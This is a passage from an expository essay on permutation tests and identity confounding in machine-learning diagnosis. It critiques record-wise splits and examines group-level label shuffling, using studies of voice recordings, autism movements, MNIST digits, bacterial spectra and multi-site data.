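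expected accuracy = 1 − (1/π) × arctan( √(2 × (K/ρ − 1)) )

This is exactly 50% when ρ = 0. When ρ = 0.5, it is 62% with two subjects per class, 55% with ten and 52% with a hundred. These figures are for differences along a single direction and assume many records per subject. In their simulations, the bias was larger with more features, because subjects who overlap on one measurement may be easy to tell apart using a hundred.

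Their EEG data had 128 channels and gave a much larger bias. Ten people looked at pictures of faces and ten others at pictures of houses, 30 pictures each. With everyone's recordings mixed across the cross-validation folds, a linear classifier told faces from houses with 82.4% accuracy. The labels were then shuffled by person, so that all of a person's recordings kept the same label. Average accuracy was still 78.5%, which means most of the classifier's apparent success came from recognising individuals.

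The p-value of just below 0.045 that Jamalabadi and colleagues report for the remaining difference is probably too low. They used the balanced permutations that Hemerik and Goeman warn about, always putting five face viewers and five house viewers into each new class. Their simulations don't remove this doubt, because they took the null distribution from newly simulated datasets instead of balanced shuffles.

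Groups can also be stimuli. In another of their experiments, the classifier had to tell from a single person's EEG whether that person was seeing a digit or a letter. Ten digits and ten letters were each shown 18 times, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the response to a few particular characters. The result was significant in 16 of 38 recording sessions when labels were shuffled trial by trial, and in 11 when they were shuffled by character, so that all trials of a character shared a label.

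Chaibub Neto and colleagues compared voice recordings in the mPower data with a task in which people tapped on the phone's screen. The tapping data were less useful than the voice data for identifying people, and more useful for detecting the disease. With 22 people and a record-wise split, p was 0.014 for tapping. The researchers suggest that a voice recording may also capture background noise and the distance between mouth and phone, which would help a classifier recognise someone who always records in the same room.

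They then repeated both analyses with about 50 people and with more than 200. The null distributions moved down towards 0.5 as the number of people grew, since it is harder to recognise one person among 240 than among 22. However, the minimum number of recordings per person was also lower in the larger sets (10 instead of 100), so the number of people may not explain the whole change. Even with 240 people, the null distribution for voice stayed far above 0.5. Putting 90% of the records in the training set instead of half tended to make people easier to identify.

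### Testing for identity confounding directly

The median of the subject-level null distribution measures how much a classifier can gain from recognising subjects. With few records, it might be above 0.5 by luck. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore added an *identity-confounding test*, which requires a null distribution for the median itself:

1. Run the disease-recognition test on the real features and write down the median shuffled AUC.
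2. Shuffle the features among all the records, so that a subject's records no longer have anything in common.
3. Run the subject-level label shuffles on these scrambled features, and write down the new median.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of new medians that are at least as high as the one from step 1.

The full test requires a lot of computing, since 1,000 feature shuffles with 300 label shuffles each meant training 300,000 classifiers. The paper also describes a shortcut, comparing the median from step 1 with a normal distribution that has mean 0.5 and variance φ². The shortcut is conservative because a single AUC varies more than a median of many. A very small p-value therefore makes the full test unnecessary, but a large one is inconclusive.

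For the mPower voice data, the paper reports a p-value of zero for both versions. The researchers divided the number of shuffles that matched or beat the real result by the total number of shuffles, without including the real data in either count, which Phipson and Smyth advise against. With 1,000 feature shuffles, the full test's p-value should be about 0.001.

The identity-confounding test can give a low p-value even when nothing except patient or control status distinguishes one person from another. In one such simulated case, patients' features averaged 1 and controls' averaged −1. The median shuffled AUC was 0.55, and the test was significant.

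A classifier cannot recognise individuals in these data, but it can still separate the 13 real patients from the 7 real controls. Suppose a shuffle assigns the label "patient" to 6 of the 7 controls and 7 of the 13 patients. Records that look like a control's are then more likely to be labelled "patient" than records that look like a patient's. This is a coincidence of the shuffle, but it holds in both the training and test sets because they contain the same people, so a classifier can learn it and score above chance.

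So a real disease effect can shift the null distribution by itself. Chaibub Neto and colleagues couldn't find a way to simulate a disease effect without also producing some identity confounding. With enough data, we should expect the identity-confounding test to be significant for any useful diagnostic measurement. The size of the shift is more informative, since a median null AUC of 0.55 indicates much less identity confounding than one of 0.95. Subtracting that median from the real AUC still wouldn't give the disease's contribution, because the disease and identity information overlap.

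The 2017 preprint recommends starting with a record-wise split and keeping it if the test finds no identity confounding. This seems like bad advice for diagnosis, because a nonsignificant result doesn't show that confounding is absent, and splitting by subject takes far less computation than training 300,000 classifiers. The 2019 paper recommends subject-wise splits for diagnostic models.

### Can underfitting explain the gap?

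Little and colleagues had debated whether subject-wise scores are too low because the model misses patterns that only the held-out people show. Shuffling the voice labels by subject is a good test of this explanation because it leaves no disease pattern for a model to learn or miss. The record-wise AUC was still about 0.95 after the shuffle, so a model can get the whole score by recognising people, and underfitting isn't needed to explain the voice result.

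The subject-wise scores could still be wrong. With 22 people split evenly, each classifier trained on only 11. For tapping, the subject-wise p-value was 0.055, versus 0.014 for the record-wise split, and the subject-wise value varied widely over 30 different splits. When the researchers used 290 people, the subject-wise p-values fell sharply. They attribute the weaker results with 22 people partly to underfitting, which more subjects can reduce.

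They conclude that underfitting alone can't explain the gap between the two kinds of score. That seems right, and it is compatible with part of Little's argument. The voice data also provide slight evidence of a signal that the subject-wise classifiers missed, even after training on 120 people. With 240 people, the real record-wise AUCs began to approach the top of the null distribution, though none of the p-values fell below 0.05.

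### Perfect accuracy in the autism study

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied the same subject-level shuffle to data from 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children, matched for age, gender, IQ and height. Each child repeatedly reached for a bottle to put it in a box, pour from it or pass it to someone, and the study analysed 40 reaches per child. Its classifiers could correctly identify every child's group from these movements. The study averaged the classifier's output over each child's movements to get one prediction per child.

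With a record-wise split, the classifier classified all 40 children correctly. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses by child 100 times, every shuffled accuracy was above 50%, and p was 0.17, so about 17 of the shuffles also gave perfect accuracy. With a subject-wise split, the classifier was right about only 30 of the 40, but p was 0.01, about the lowest value possible with 100 shuffles. The 75% score is therefore much better evidence about autism than the 100% score.

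The researchers conclude that the record-wise classifiers had not learned the difference between the groups, but the p-value of 0.17 can't quite show that. Once accuracy has reached 100%, a real signal can't raise it further, and every shuffle that also reaches 100% raises the p-value. Jamalabadi and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in simulations, where the subject-level test was slightly too conservative when subjects differed much more than classes did.

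A further experiment supports the conclusion better. When the researchers chose the classifier's settings using record-wise splits, its accuracy on children who were not in the training data was 58%, which was not significantly above chance (p = 0.11). Choosing the settings using subject-wise splits raised the accuracy to 75%. So splitting by record can lead an analyst to build a worse model, as well as to overrate it.

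Record-wise accuracy was already 100% with four training children, but subject-wise accuracy was at chance with four or ten, 61% with 20 and 75% with 39. Subject-wise accuracy was still rising at 39 children, which suggests that a larger study would do better and that some underfitting remained.

### Twelve people out of twenty

An analyst who holds out whole subjects but shuffles labels by record will still get the wrong p-value, because the null distribution has the right centre but is too narrow.

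Suppose a test set has 20 subjects with 100 records each, and the records are fully correlated, so that the classifier gets either all or none of a subject's records right. An accuracy of 0.60 means it was right about 12 people. If the classifier is useless, each person is like a coin toss, and the standard deviation of the accuracy is

by subject: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.112

by record: √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0112

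The score is 0.10 above chance, which is about 0.9 standard deviations by subject and 8.9 by record. Twenty coin tosses give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time, so p should be about 0.25 by subject. Counting by record gives p of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The two standard deviations differ by a factor of ten because the design effect is 100.

A useless classifier will often produce such false positives. When labels are shuffled by record, any accuracy above about 0.518 is significant at the 5% level, so being right about 11 of the 20 people is enough, which happens by luck 41% of the time. A two-sided test, which also counts scores below chance, gives a significant result unless the classifier is right about exactly ten people, so its false positive rate is 82%.

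Less extreme data give similar results. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated wearable-sensor data with 8 to 30 time windows per person and an intraclass correlation of about 0.74. The labels were unrelated to the data, and every method used the same subject-wise folds. The table shows how often each method gave a significant result at the 5% level.

| Method | 20 people | 40 people | 80 people |
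|---|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney test on windows | 70% | 77% | 80% |
| Resampling windows | 68% | 77% | 80% |
| Resampling people | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Shuffling people's labels | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Adding people didn't help the window-based methods, because it also added windows. The average AUC was between 0.48 and 0.53, so the scores were sound and all of the error came from how the analyst judged them. Each figure comes from only 40 to 60 simulated datasets, so the 10% false positive rate for shuffling 20 people's labels is compatible with the correct 5%.

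The same thing happens without a classifier. PERMANOVA is a permutation test that ecologists use to compare communities of species, based on how much the samples differ. In *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA*, Manage, Accorsi and colleagues (2026) took 250 real stool samples from people who had each given several, and assigned each person a random label. Shuffling by sample gave a false positive in 73.8% of simulations, compared with 5.4% when they shuffled by person. Adding the person to the statistical model as an extra variable, after the label, gave a false positive in every simulation.

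### Splitting and shuffling by subject

For a diagnostic model, the most useful combination is the remaining one, a subject-wise split with a subject-level shuffle. The split keeps the centre of the null distribution near chance, and the shuffle gives it the right width. With 20 test subjects and fully correlated records within each subject, by the coin-toss calculation, a classifier must classify at least 15 subjects (75%) correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

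*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a paper on classifying eye movements, cites Ojala and Garriga for its permutation test but shuffles labels by participant instead of by record whenever a label is constant within each participant.

Alve applied this combination to two real datasets. The first has 788 week-long windows of wrist movement from 55 people, 23 of them with depression. The AUC was 0.928, and none of 201 shuffles reached it, so p = 0.005. The second has 1,938 windows of smartphone data from 38 students, seven of whom scored above a cut-off for depression. The AUC was 0.636 and p was 0.17. The second dataset provides much weaker evidence despite having more than twice as many windows. Seven positive cases are too few to detect anything but a strong effect, so this result doesn't show that smartphone data is unrelated to depression.

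Even when labels are shuffled by subject, the test is unreliable if the analyst doesn't repeat the whole procedure for each shuffle. In another of Alve's simulations with no real effect, the analyst tried eight models and kept the best. Repeating that search for every shuffle gave a false positive rate of 4%, while refitting only the winning model gave 24%. These rates are rough because each setting had only 25 to 30 datasets. Alve also found that reusing folds balanced for the real labels lowered the average shuffled AUC to 0.471 in the wrist data. Rebuilding the folds after each shuffle returned it to about 0.5.

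Even when labels are correctly shuffled by subject, a permutation test can't show whether a model detects a disease or something associated with it, such as the site where the data was collected. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) describes a model that detects Parkinson's from the way people walk. Its 133 participants came from three sites, one with only patients, one with only controls and one with both. The model reached an AUC of 0.908 on people held out of training. Shuffling diagnoses among all participants gave an average AUC of 0.498, with a standard deviation of 0.064, so the real score looks decisive.

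Shuffling labels only within sites gave an average score of 0.867 with a standard deviation of 0.031, so the real score is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. A model could do well on new people by detecting their site, for instance from differences in equipment. But only the 35 people at the mixed site could get a different label in this shuffle. The other 98 kept their real diagnoses, so the shuffled data also preserved much of any real effect of Parkinson's on walking. We therefore can't tell from the high average how much of the score came from the site and how much from the disease.

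## Can shuffling group labels show that a model has learned a real signal?

A low p-value from a group-level shuffle is evidence that the labels are associated with something the model can detect in the groups. It doesn't show what that something is, and the p-value can be high even when there is something to detect. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (Dushan Wadduwage, Dineth Jayakody and Leonidas Zimianitis, January 2026) proposes the shuffle as a general test of whether a biomedical model is trustworthy, and both limits apply to that use.

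The researchers were responding to a pattern in phase microscopy, which measures how cells shift the phase of light, and Raman spectroscopy, which measures how molecules scatter laser light. They collected 13 studies from these fields that trained models on thousands to hundreds of thousands of records and reported accuracies near 100%. The records often came from only tens of animals, patients or bacterial strains, and the researchers suspect that some of the models aren't trustworthy.

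### The proposed test

The data come from several groups, and all records in a group share one label. The researchers train a classifier on the real labels and measure its test accuracy, T_obs. They then shuffle the labels among whole groups and retrain and retest the classifier to get a new accuracy, T. They repeat this for every distinct labelling.

With M distinct labellings, the p-value is

p = (number of labellings with T ≥ T_obs) / M

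The researchers report the lowest possible p-value, 1/M, beside their results. This is good practice because readers can see at once whether a test could have been significant.

The null hypothesis comes from the Rubin causal model, a framework that defines a treatment's effect by comparing what would happen to the same unit with and without it. The researchers treat a group's label W as a treatment and write

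x_i ⊥ W_b(i) | b(i)

where b(i) is the group that record i comes from. In words, once we know a record's group, its label tells us nothing more about its features x_i. Taken literally, this is true of every dataset with one label per group, however large the effect of the disease, because the group already determines the label. To get a hypothesis that the test can reject, we have to imagine that each group could have had a different label. The null hypothesis is then that its records would have looked the same, and that every labelling was equally likely.

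### An older version of the test

This procedure is nearly identical to the disease-recognition test that Chaibub Neto and colleagues described in 2017 and published in 2019. The 2026 paper cites neither version, nor the paper by Saeb and colleagues that prompted them. The 2026 researchers write that earlier permutation tests generally shuffle single records or features. This is true of Ojala and Garriga, whom they cite, but Chaibub Neto and colleagues had already shuffled labels by subject, for the same reason the 2026 researchers do.

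The 2026 version uses every possible labelling where feasible, so it can't produce a p-value of zero. It also applies the idea to neural networks and to groups other than people. But its tables give only the real accuracy and the p-value, whereas the older papers also report the centre of the shuffled scores, which shows how much of a model's performance could come from recognising groups.

The 2017 preprint also states that the test assumes a well-tuned classifier, so that a failure to find the disease reflects the data and not a poor classifier. The 2026 paper leaves this assumption unstated.

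### Digits with and without a cue

The researchers first tried the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used the ten digits as groups, labelled 0 to 4 "treated" and 5 to 9 "untreated", and rotated the treated digits by about the same angle. They retrained each network for all 252 ways to choose five digits out of ten.

Without the rotation, the two classes differ only in which digits they contain. A small convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, still reached 98.5% accuracy. The p-value was 0.91, so about nine in ten of the labellings gave accuracy at least as high.

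A network that can tell ten digits apart can learn any grouping of them, because it can attach any label to each digit. It can learn that 3 is "treated" and 7 is "untreated" as easily as the reverse. Some groupings are harder than others, though. The real one separates 4 from 9 and 3 from 8, so confusing two digits that look alike often produces the wrong label. This probably explains why p was 0.91 and not closer to 0.5.

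Shuffling the labels is most useful in a case like this. It shows that the network could have reached 98.5% accuracy for almost any arbitrary grouping, so that accuracy doesn't prove that the classes differ.

The table shows the results as the researchers increased the rotation. The transformer is a network that relates all parts of an image to each other, and the last column shows results for a much smaller version.

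| Rotation | Small convolutional network | Transformer | Reduced transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98.5%, p = 0.908 | 95.6%, p = 0.536 | 82.2%, p = 0.588 |
| 5° | 98.9%, p = 0.728 | 96.6%, p = 0.296 | 83.7%, p = 0.472 |
| 10° | 99.7%, p = 0.008 | 96.9%, p = 0.236 | 87.8%, p = 0.176 |
| 20° | 99.7%, p = 0.008 | 95.8%, p = 0.604 | 89.6%, p = 0.052 |
| 30° | 99.8%, p = 0.004 | 98.5%, p = 0.004 | 92.0%, p = 0.016 |
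| 45° | 99.9%, p = 0.008 | 97.2%, p = 0.336 | 93.2%, p = 0.012 |
| 90° | 99.9%, p = 0.008 | 98.8%, p = 0.012 | 93.4%, p = 0.004 |

The convolutional network detected the cue from 10° on. The recurring p-value of 0.008 is 2/252, which means that only two of the 252 labellings, the real one and the one with every label swapped, score that high. Detection at 10° wasn't fully reliable. Over five repetitions the p-value averaged 0.048 with a standard deviation of 0.092, so at least one repetition must have had a p-value above 0.05.

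The transformer mostly failed to detect the rotation. Its low p-value at 30° did not replicate, as the average over five repetitions was 0.64, and only the 90° rotation gave consistently low values. The researchers suggest that the transformer was too strong for the task and came close to maximum accuracy for every labelling. After they reduced it from six processing blocks to one and made other cuts, the p-values fell steadily as the angle grew.

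That can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional network's accuracies were even closer to 100% and its test worked. The variation between repetitions suggests that the transformer's training was also unstable. At 10°, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points between repetitions, compared with 0.2 for the convolutional network. The rotation improved the convolutional network's accuracy by only about one point, a gain too small to detect with the transformer's level of noise. The reduced transformer gained 11 points between 0° and 90°, which is much easier to detect. One could check this explanation by averaging several training runs for every labelling, including the real one.

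A second experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and tinted five of the ten item types red. Without the tint, the convolutional network scored 93.7% with p = 0.41. With a moderate tint, it scored 97.5% with p = 0.024, and the transformer did about the same, so both networks passed this time.

### Were whole groups held out?

Neither the paper nor its supplement states whether the researchers split the data by record or by group, but the results show that they split the digits by record. The network's accuracy of 98.5% is possible only if images of the same digits were in both the training and test sets. If the test set had consisted of digits missing from the training set, such as 4 and 9, an unrotated image would have given the network no information about which label the researchers had chosen for it, and accuracy would have been around 50% or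 worse.

The evidence for the bacterial images is less direct. The researchers write that they followed the set-up of an earlier study that Wadduwage co-wrote, *Highly sensitive quantitative phase microscopy and deep learning* (Ahmad, Hettiarachchi and colleagues, 2023). That study split 472,795 images of 21 strains by image, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so the same strains appear in all three parts.

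According to the 2026 paper, shuffled labels shouldn't give better-than-chance accuracy if the null hypothesis is true, and a trustworthy model should fail on them. Both statements apply to a test that holds out whole groups, but not to one that splits by record. The convolutional network passed the test at 45°, but it could still recognise digits, so it almost certainly scored well above 90% on most of the shuffled labellings too.

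The 99.7% at 10° also describes only new images of digits the network had already seen.

### Little room at the top

As with the perfect scores in the autism study, a record-wise split can also hide a real signal. A simple model, which is ours and not the researchers', shows how much room is left. Suppose a network recognises the group behind a share r of the test records and gets all of these right. For the other records it relies on the real signal, which gives the correct label with probability s. When we shuffle the labels, the signal is useless and the network has to guess:

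accuracy with shuffled labels = r + (1 − r) × 0.5

accuracy with real labels = r + (1 − r) × s

The signal therefore raises accuracy by (1 − r) × (s − 0.5). For a strong signal with s = 0.9, accuracy rises from 75% to 95% if the network recognises half of the records, but only from 98.5% to 99.7% if it recognises 97% of them. The latter two figures happen to match the convolutional network's scores at 0° and 10°. If the network recognises all of the records, accuracy is 100% under every labelling, so p is always 1.

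The same signal can therefore give a low or a high p-value, depending on how recognisable the groups are. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a shuffled AUC of 0.95 for voices, so even a perfect disease signal could have raised the AUC by only 0.05.

If a model does as well on shuffled labels as on real ones, its accuracy is no evidence of a signal. The 2026 researchers conclude that such a model is unreliable, but the result doesn't show that the features contain no signal, or that a model trained on them would fail on new groups. Holding out whole groups would remove the ceiling, since shuffled accuracy would be around 50% and a signal with s = 0.9 could produce 90% accuracy.

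### Bacteria under the microscope

The researchers then applied the test to five tasks with real bacteria. The numbers of labellings follow from the numbers of strains or isolates in each class. (An isolate is a bacterial culture grown from one sample.)

| Task | Groups | Labellings | Lowest p | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant or susceptible (microscopy) | 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 72% | 0.31 |
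| Gram-positive or Gram-negative (microscopy) | 3 and 7 | 120 | 0.008 | 76% | 0.34 |
| *Acinetobacter* or *Klebsiella* (microscopy) | 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 | 77% | 0.048 |
| Penicillin or meropenem group (Raman) | 7 and 8 | 6,435 | 0.0002 | 75–80% | 0.001–0.105 |
| MRSA or MSSA (Raman) | 2 and 3 | 10 | 0.1 | 70–80% | 0.8–1.0 |

The resistance result is a reason for caution about the 2023 study. Ahmad and colleagues reported 96.4% accuracy for antibiotic resistance after pooling the predictions for several images of the same kind. They also showed that a network could identify strains from their images, recognising 19 of the 21 strains every time when 127 images were pooled. Since each strain is either resistant or not, a model could predict resistance by recognising the strain.

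In the new test on ten of the strains, nearly a third of the labellings did at least as well as the real one (p = 0.31). Training a network from scratch raised the accuracy from 72% to 80%, but it also raised the p-value to 0.61. We would expect this if the extra accuracy came from recognising strains. These results don't prove that the 96.4% was spurious, because the researchers didn't rerun the original analysis with its 21 strains.

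The Gram result shows why a high p-value is hard to interpret. Gram-positive bacteria have cell walls 20 to 80 nanometres thick, compared with 1.5 to 10 nanometres for Gram-negative ones, and Ahmad and colleagues chose a microscope that can detect height differences of about 2 nanometres. The classes therefore differ physically, even if the microscope measures the thickness of the whole cell rather than the wall alone. But with only three Gram-positive strains, from two species of different shapes, the test could easily miss a real difference. The accuracy of 76% is also only slightly better than always answering "Gram-negative", which would be right 70% of the time if all ten strains contributed equally.

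Only the comparison between the two species gave a significant microscopy result. Six of the 126 labellings, including the real one, scored at least as high as the real one. The researchers call this evidence weak, and it is weaker still because it comes from one of three tests. If none of the three tasks had a signal and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level about 14% of the time.

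### Antibiotic groups

Ho, Jean and colleagues (2019) collected the Raman data for *Rapid identification of pathogenic bacteria using Raman spectroscopy and deep learning*, measuring about 2,000 spectra from each of 30 bacterial and yeast isolates. One task in the 2026 paper was to distinguish isolates that doctors would normally treat with penicillin from those they would treat with meropenem.

A simple neural network was 75.0% accurate with p = 0.105. An improved network reached 77.8% with p = 0.001, and RamanNet, a network designed for Raman spectra, reached 80.1% with p = 0.015. The researchers take this as a sign that their test can distinguish a dataset with no signal from a model that is too weak. But the first p-value alone could not have distinguished them. That took a better model, which illustrates the tuning assumption from the 2017 preprint.

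Trying several models and reporting the best normally makes a p-value too low. Here, correcting for this by multiplying 0.001 by three still gives only 0.003. A bigger concern is that the supplement lists different learning rates for the two Raman tasks without explaining how the researchers chose them. If they picked the rates that worked best on the real labels and reused them for the shuffled ones, the real labels had an advantage.

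### Five isolates of *Staphylococcus aureus*

The last task was to distinguish methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) from the methicillin-susceptible kind (MSSA). Two MRSA and three MSSA isolates can be labelled in only 10 ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, and even the strongest signal couldn't have been significant at the 5% level. The three networks gave p-values of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9. The researchers read this as a consensus that the spectra contain no sign of methicillin resistance.

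The data don't support that conclusion. The real labelling did rank near the bottom of the ten labellings, so the networks clearly found other differences between these isolates easier to learn, which is a reason to distrust accuracies of 70 to 80% on this dataset. But all three networks used the same five isolates, so their agreement adds little evidence, and five isolates are too few to show what is true of MRSA in general.

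Tests on new isolates are more informative. Ho and colleagues got 89% accuracy in distinguishing MRSA from MSSA when they tested their network on fresh cultures of the same isolates. They argue that separate cultures rule out batch effects, but a fresh culture can still be recognisable as the same isolate. On isolates from new patients, accuracy fell to 62%, or 65% after further training on other patients' isolates. With so few patients, guessing could produce similar scores. The reported error margins of 6 to 7 points account for variation in which spectra were picked, but not for the uncertainty about patients.

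A much larger study did find a signal. In *Prediction of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus and carbapenem-resistant Klebsiella pneumoniae from Raman spectra*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained an adapted version of RamanNet on 266 *S. aureus* isolates and tested it on 722 others. They averaged the scores of 20 spectra to get one prediction per isolate, and reached an accuracy of 88% and an AUC of 0.92.

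Lin and colleagues' isolates came from two collections, but this can't explain the result. MRSA made up 58% of one collection and 48% of the other, so a model that only recognised the collection would be right about 54% of the time. They mixed the bacteria with silver nanoparticles, which strengthen the Raman signal, and used a different laser, so their study doesn't show that the 2019 spectra contain the same information. But it makes it very hard to argue from five isolates that Raman spectra can't reveal methicillin resistance.

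### Making the test cheaper

Retraining a network for thousands of labellings is slow, and the 2026 paper has two ways to save time. The first is to train most of the network only once, without labels, and then retrain only a small classifier for each labelling. For the training without labels, the researchers used a *masked autoencoder*, which hides parts of each input and learns to fill them in. The shortcut is valid because training without labels can't give the real labelling an advantage.

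The total time fell from almost 11 hours to about 23 minutes for the microscopy task on resistance, and from 36 minutes to 23 for the antibiotic groups, but accuracy dropped by 6 to 8 points in both tasks. The faster test therefore uses a different, weaker classifier, and its p-value doesn't automatically apply to the one the researchers would want to use.

The second way to reduce computation is to try only a random sample of the labellings. In the antibiotic task, the p-value stabilized after 1,000 of the 6,435 labellings. If the true p-value is 0.015, an estimate from 1,000 random labellings has a standard deviation of about 0.004, which is precise enough to call the result significant. Near 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.007, so an estimate of 0.045 would need more labellings to determine whether the true p-value is below 0.05.

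### Association and cause

The researchers describe their p-values as a measure of "causal significance". This reading works in a randomised experiment, where chance alone decides which units get the treatment, but nobody assigned antibiotic resistance to these strains at random. Resistant strains may differ from susceptible ones in many other ways, and shuffling the labels breaks their link to all of these differences at once. A low p-value therefore shows that the labels are associated with something in the records, which could be the trait of interest or anything that tends to accompany it.

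In the microscopy data, all five *Klebsiella* strains in the 2023 collection were resistant, so a model could predict resistance partly by recognising the species. The difference between *Acinetobacter* and *Klebsiella* (p = 0.048) could come from the bacteria or from how the researchers prepared them. *Klebsiella* stuck easily to the silicon surface under the microscope but *Acinetobacter* didn't, so for *Acinetobacter* Ahmad and colleagues used a more concentrated sample, left it for about an hour instead of half an hour, and washed off the loose cells.

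The low p-values for the antibiotic groups also have a simple alternative explanation. Ho and colleagues assigned the treatments by species, so isolates of the same species always share a label. Most shuffles give different labels to some isolates of the same species, which makes the task harder if their spectra are similar. The model can therefore score higher on the real labels than on most shuffled ones just because the real labels keep each species together.

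More groups wouldn't solve this, because a confounder such as the recording site in the Parkinson's gait study would still be correlated with the label. Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched patients and controls by age because otherwise their test couldn't have distinguished a model that recognises Parkinson's from one that recognises older people.

An association can still be useful for diagnosis. Some of the spectral differences that Lin and colleagues found are close to the peaks of staphyloxanthin, a pigment linked more closely to the bacterium's ability to cause disease than to its resistance. If the pigment reliably accompanies resistance, a model can use it to predict resistance. But the association may be weaker in another country or a few years later, and a p-value from the original isolates doesn't measure that risk.

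A stronger causal test would compare bacteria that differ only in their resistance. The 2019 dataset includes one such pair, from a single strain of *S. aureus* with and without the resistance gene *mecA*. One pair isn't enough, because any accidental difference between the two cultures would look like an effect of the gene. With six independent pairs, an analyst could swap labels within each pair, which gives 2⁶ = 64 labellings. Each labelling ties with its mirror image, so the lowest possible p-value would be 2/64, or about 0.03.

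## Which level should be shuffled when there are several?

The evidence for the Parkinson's gait model looked decisive when the researchers shuffled diagnoses among all 133 participants, and much weaker when they shuffled only within sites. Both shuffles kept each person's records together, but that isn't enough to decide what to shuffle when people are also grouped by site. Researchers follow different rules, which can give different results on the same data. Some shuffle the unit that the label belongs to, some favour the highest level of grouping, and some shuffle only within sites or batches so that differences between them can't produce the result.

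### The unit that has the label

The first rule comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984) introduced the term pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* and found the error in 27% of 176 experimental studies, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher tests whether maple leaves rot at different rates in one metre of water and in ten by sinking eight bags of leaves at each depth and measuring the loss after a month. If all eight bags at each depth lie on one spot, a significant difference shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. The spot is the unit that has a depth, and the bags are only a way to measure it.

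In a permutation test, the analyst would therefore shuffle depths among spots. Shuffling bags always allows 12,870 relabellings, but the number for spots depends on how the researcher placed the bags:

| Bags at each depth | Spots in total | Relabellings of spots |
|---|---|---|
| One at each of eight spots | 16 | 12,870 |
| Two at each of four spots | 8 | 70 |
| Four at each of two spots | 4 | 6 |
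| Eight at one spot | 2 | 2 |

When the label is a diagnosis, the unit to shuffle is the person. The right unit isn't always so obvious. In the bacterial data, Ho and colleagues assigned antibiotic treatments by species, so by Hurlbert's rule a test of those labels should shuffle species, but the 2026 test shuffled isolates.

One dataset can also have labels at two levels, and each level needs its own shuffle. In the seedling experiment from UW Pressbooks, an invented watering treatment applied to whole blocks of land, while the real treatments, such as removing litter or the dominant plant, applied to plots within the blocks. The analyst tests the watering by shuffling whole blocks and the real treatments by shuffling plots within each block. The second test has (4!)⁴ = 331,776 possible permutations and gives p = 0.046.

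Schank and Koehnle object in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem* that Hurlbert's idea became a highly influential doctrine among biologists, with criteria for accepting or rejecting manuscripts, but received very little critical analysis. Hurlbert himself, replying to another critic twenty years after the original paper, pointed out that some experiments without replicated treatments still allow valid tests.

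The rule identifies the right unit for a diagnosis, but it doesn't account for other differences between those units. If all the patients come from one clinic and all the controls from another, the study has the same problem as the leaf bags on two spots, however many people each clinic recruits.

### The highest level

Vasquez and colleagues recommended splitting data at the highest level of the hierarchy. Shuffling at that level is also correct when the label belongs to it. If some hospitals adopt a new scanner and others don't, a test of the scanner's effect should shuffle whole hospitals.

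Shuffling the highest units fails when the label varies within them. Every block in the seedling experiment contains all four treatments. If the analyst moves whole blocks and keeps the plots in order, every plot still has its original treatment, so p is always 1.

When sites contain different mixtures of patients and controls, the analyst can compromise by exchanging the label patterns of whole sites and also shuffling people within each site. Winkler and colleagues developed this multi-level method.

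### Twelve subjects at three unbalanced sites

Suppose a study has six cases and six controls, as in the earlier 12-subject example, but one site recruited four cases, another four controls, and the third two of each. Shuffling across all sites still allows 924 relabellings. Shuffling within sites can change the labels only at the mixed site, which leaves six relabellings, compared with 216 in the balanced version of the study.

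A model that uses only a person's site shows what the free shuffle can detect. Each held-out person's score is the share of cases among the other three people at their site. The cases at the first site score 1 and the controls at the second score 0. At the mixed site, the cases score 1/3 and the controls 2/3, so the model ranks those cases below those controls. Overall, it ranks 32 of the 36 case–control pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.89.

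Only 36 of the 924 relabellings produce one site with all cases, one with all controls and one evenly mixed. These all give an AUC of 0.89, and the others give at most 0.67. The free shuffle therefore gives p = 36/924, or 0.039, for a model that uses no information about the disease.

| What the analyst shuffles | Relabellings | Smallest p-value | p-value of the site-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
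| All subjects freely | 924 | 0.002 | 0.039 |
| Whole sites, and subjects within sites | 36 | 0.056 | 1 |
| Subjects within sites only | 6 | 0.17 | 1 |

(The first two minimums count the tie between a labelling and its mirror image. Within-site shuffling can't produce the mirror image, because the labels at two of the sites never change.)

The free shuffle is a valid test of the null hypothesis that diagnosis is unrelated to the data by any route. That hypothesis is false here because diagnosis is related to site and site affects the data. The p-value of 0.039 is the chance that random diagnoses would line up with the sites this well. A rejection may therefore reflect the disease, the site or both.

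Within-site shuffling tests a narrower hypothesis, that diagnosis is unrelated to the data among people from the same site, but only four people can provide evidence against it. Recruiting a hundred more patients at the first site would still leave six possible relabellings, while adding two cases and two controls at the mixed site would raise the number to 70. In the original study, even a perfect model couldn't get a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17), so the effects of disease and site can hardly be separated.

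Shuffling whole sites as well gives more relabellings, but it also assumes that a site's other characteristics are unrelated to its mix of patients and controls. This might hold for three similar hospitals, but it is much less plausible if the all-patient site is a specialist clinic with its own equipment and older patients.

When every site has a similar share of cases, within-site shuffling loses little statistical power and seems the better default. It accounts only for differences between sites. If one hospital measured its patients in the morning and its controls in the afternoon, shuffling within that hospital would not correct for the time of day.

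### Batches that line up with the diagnosis

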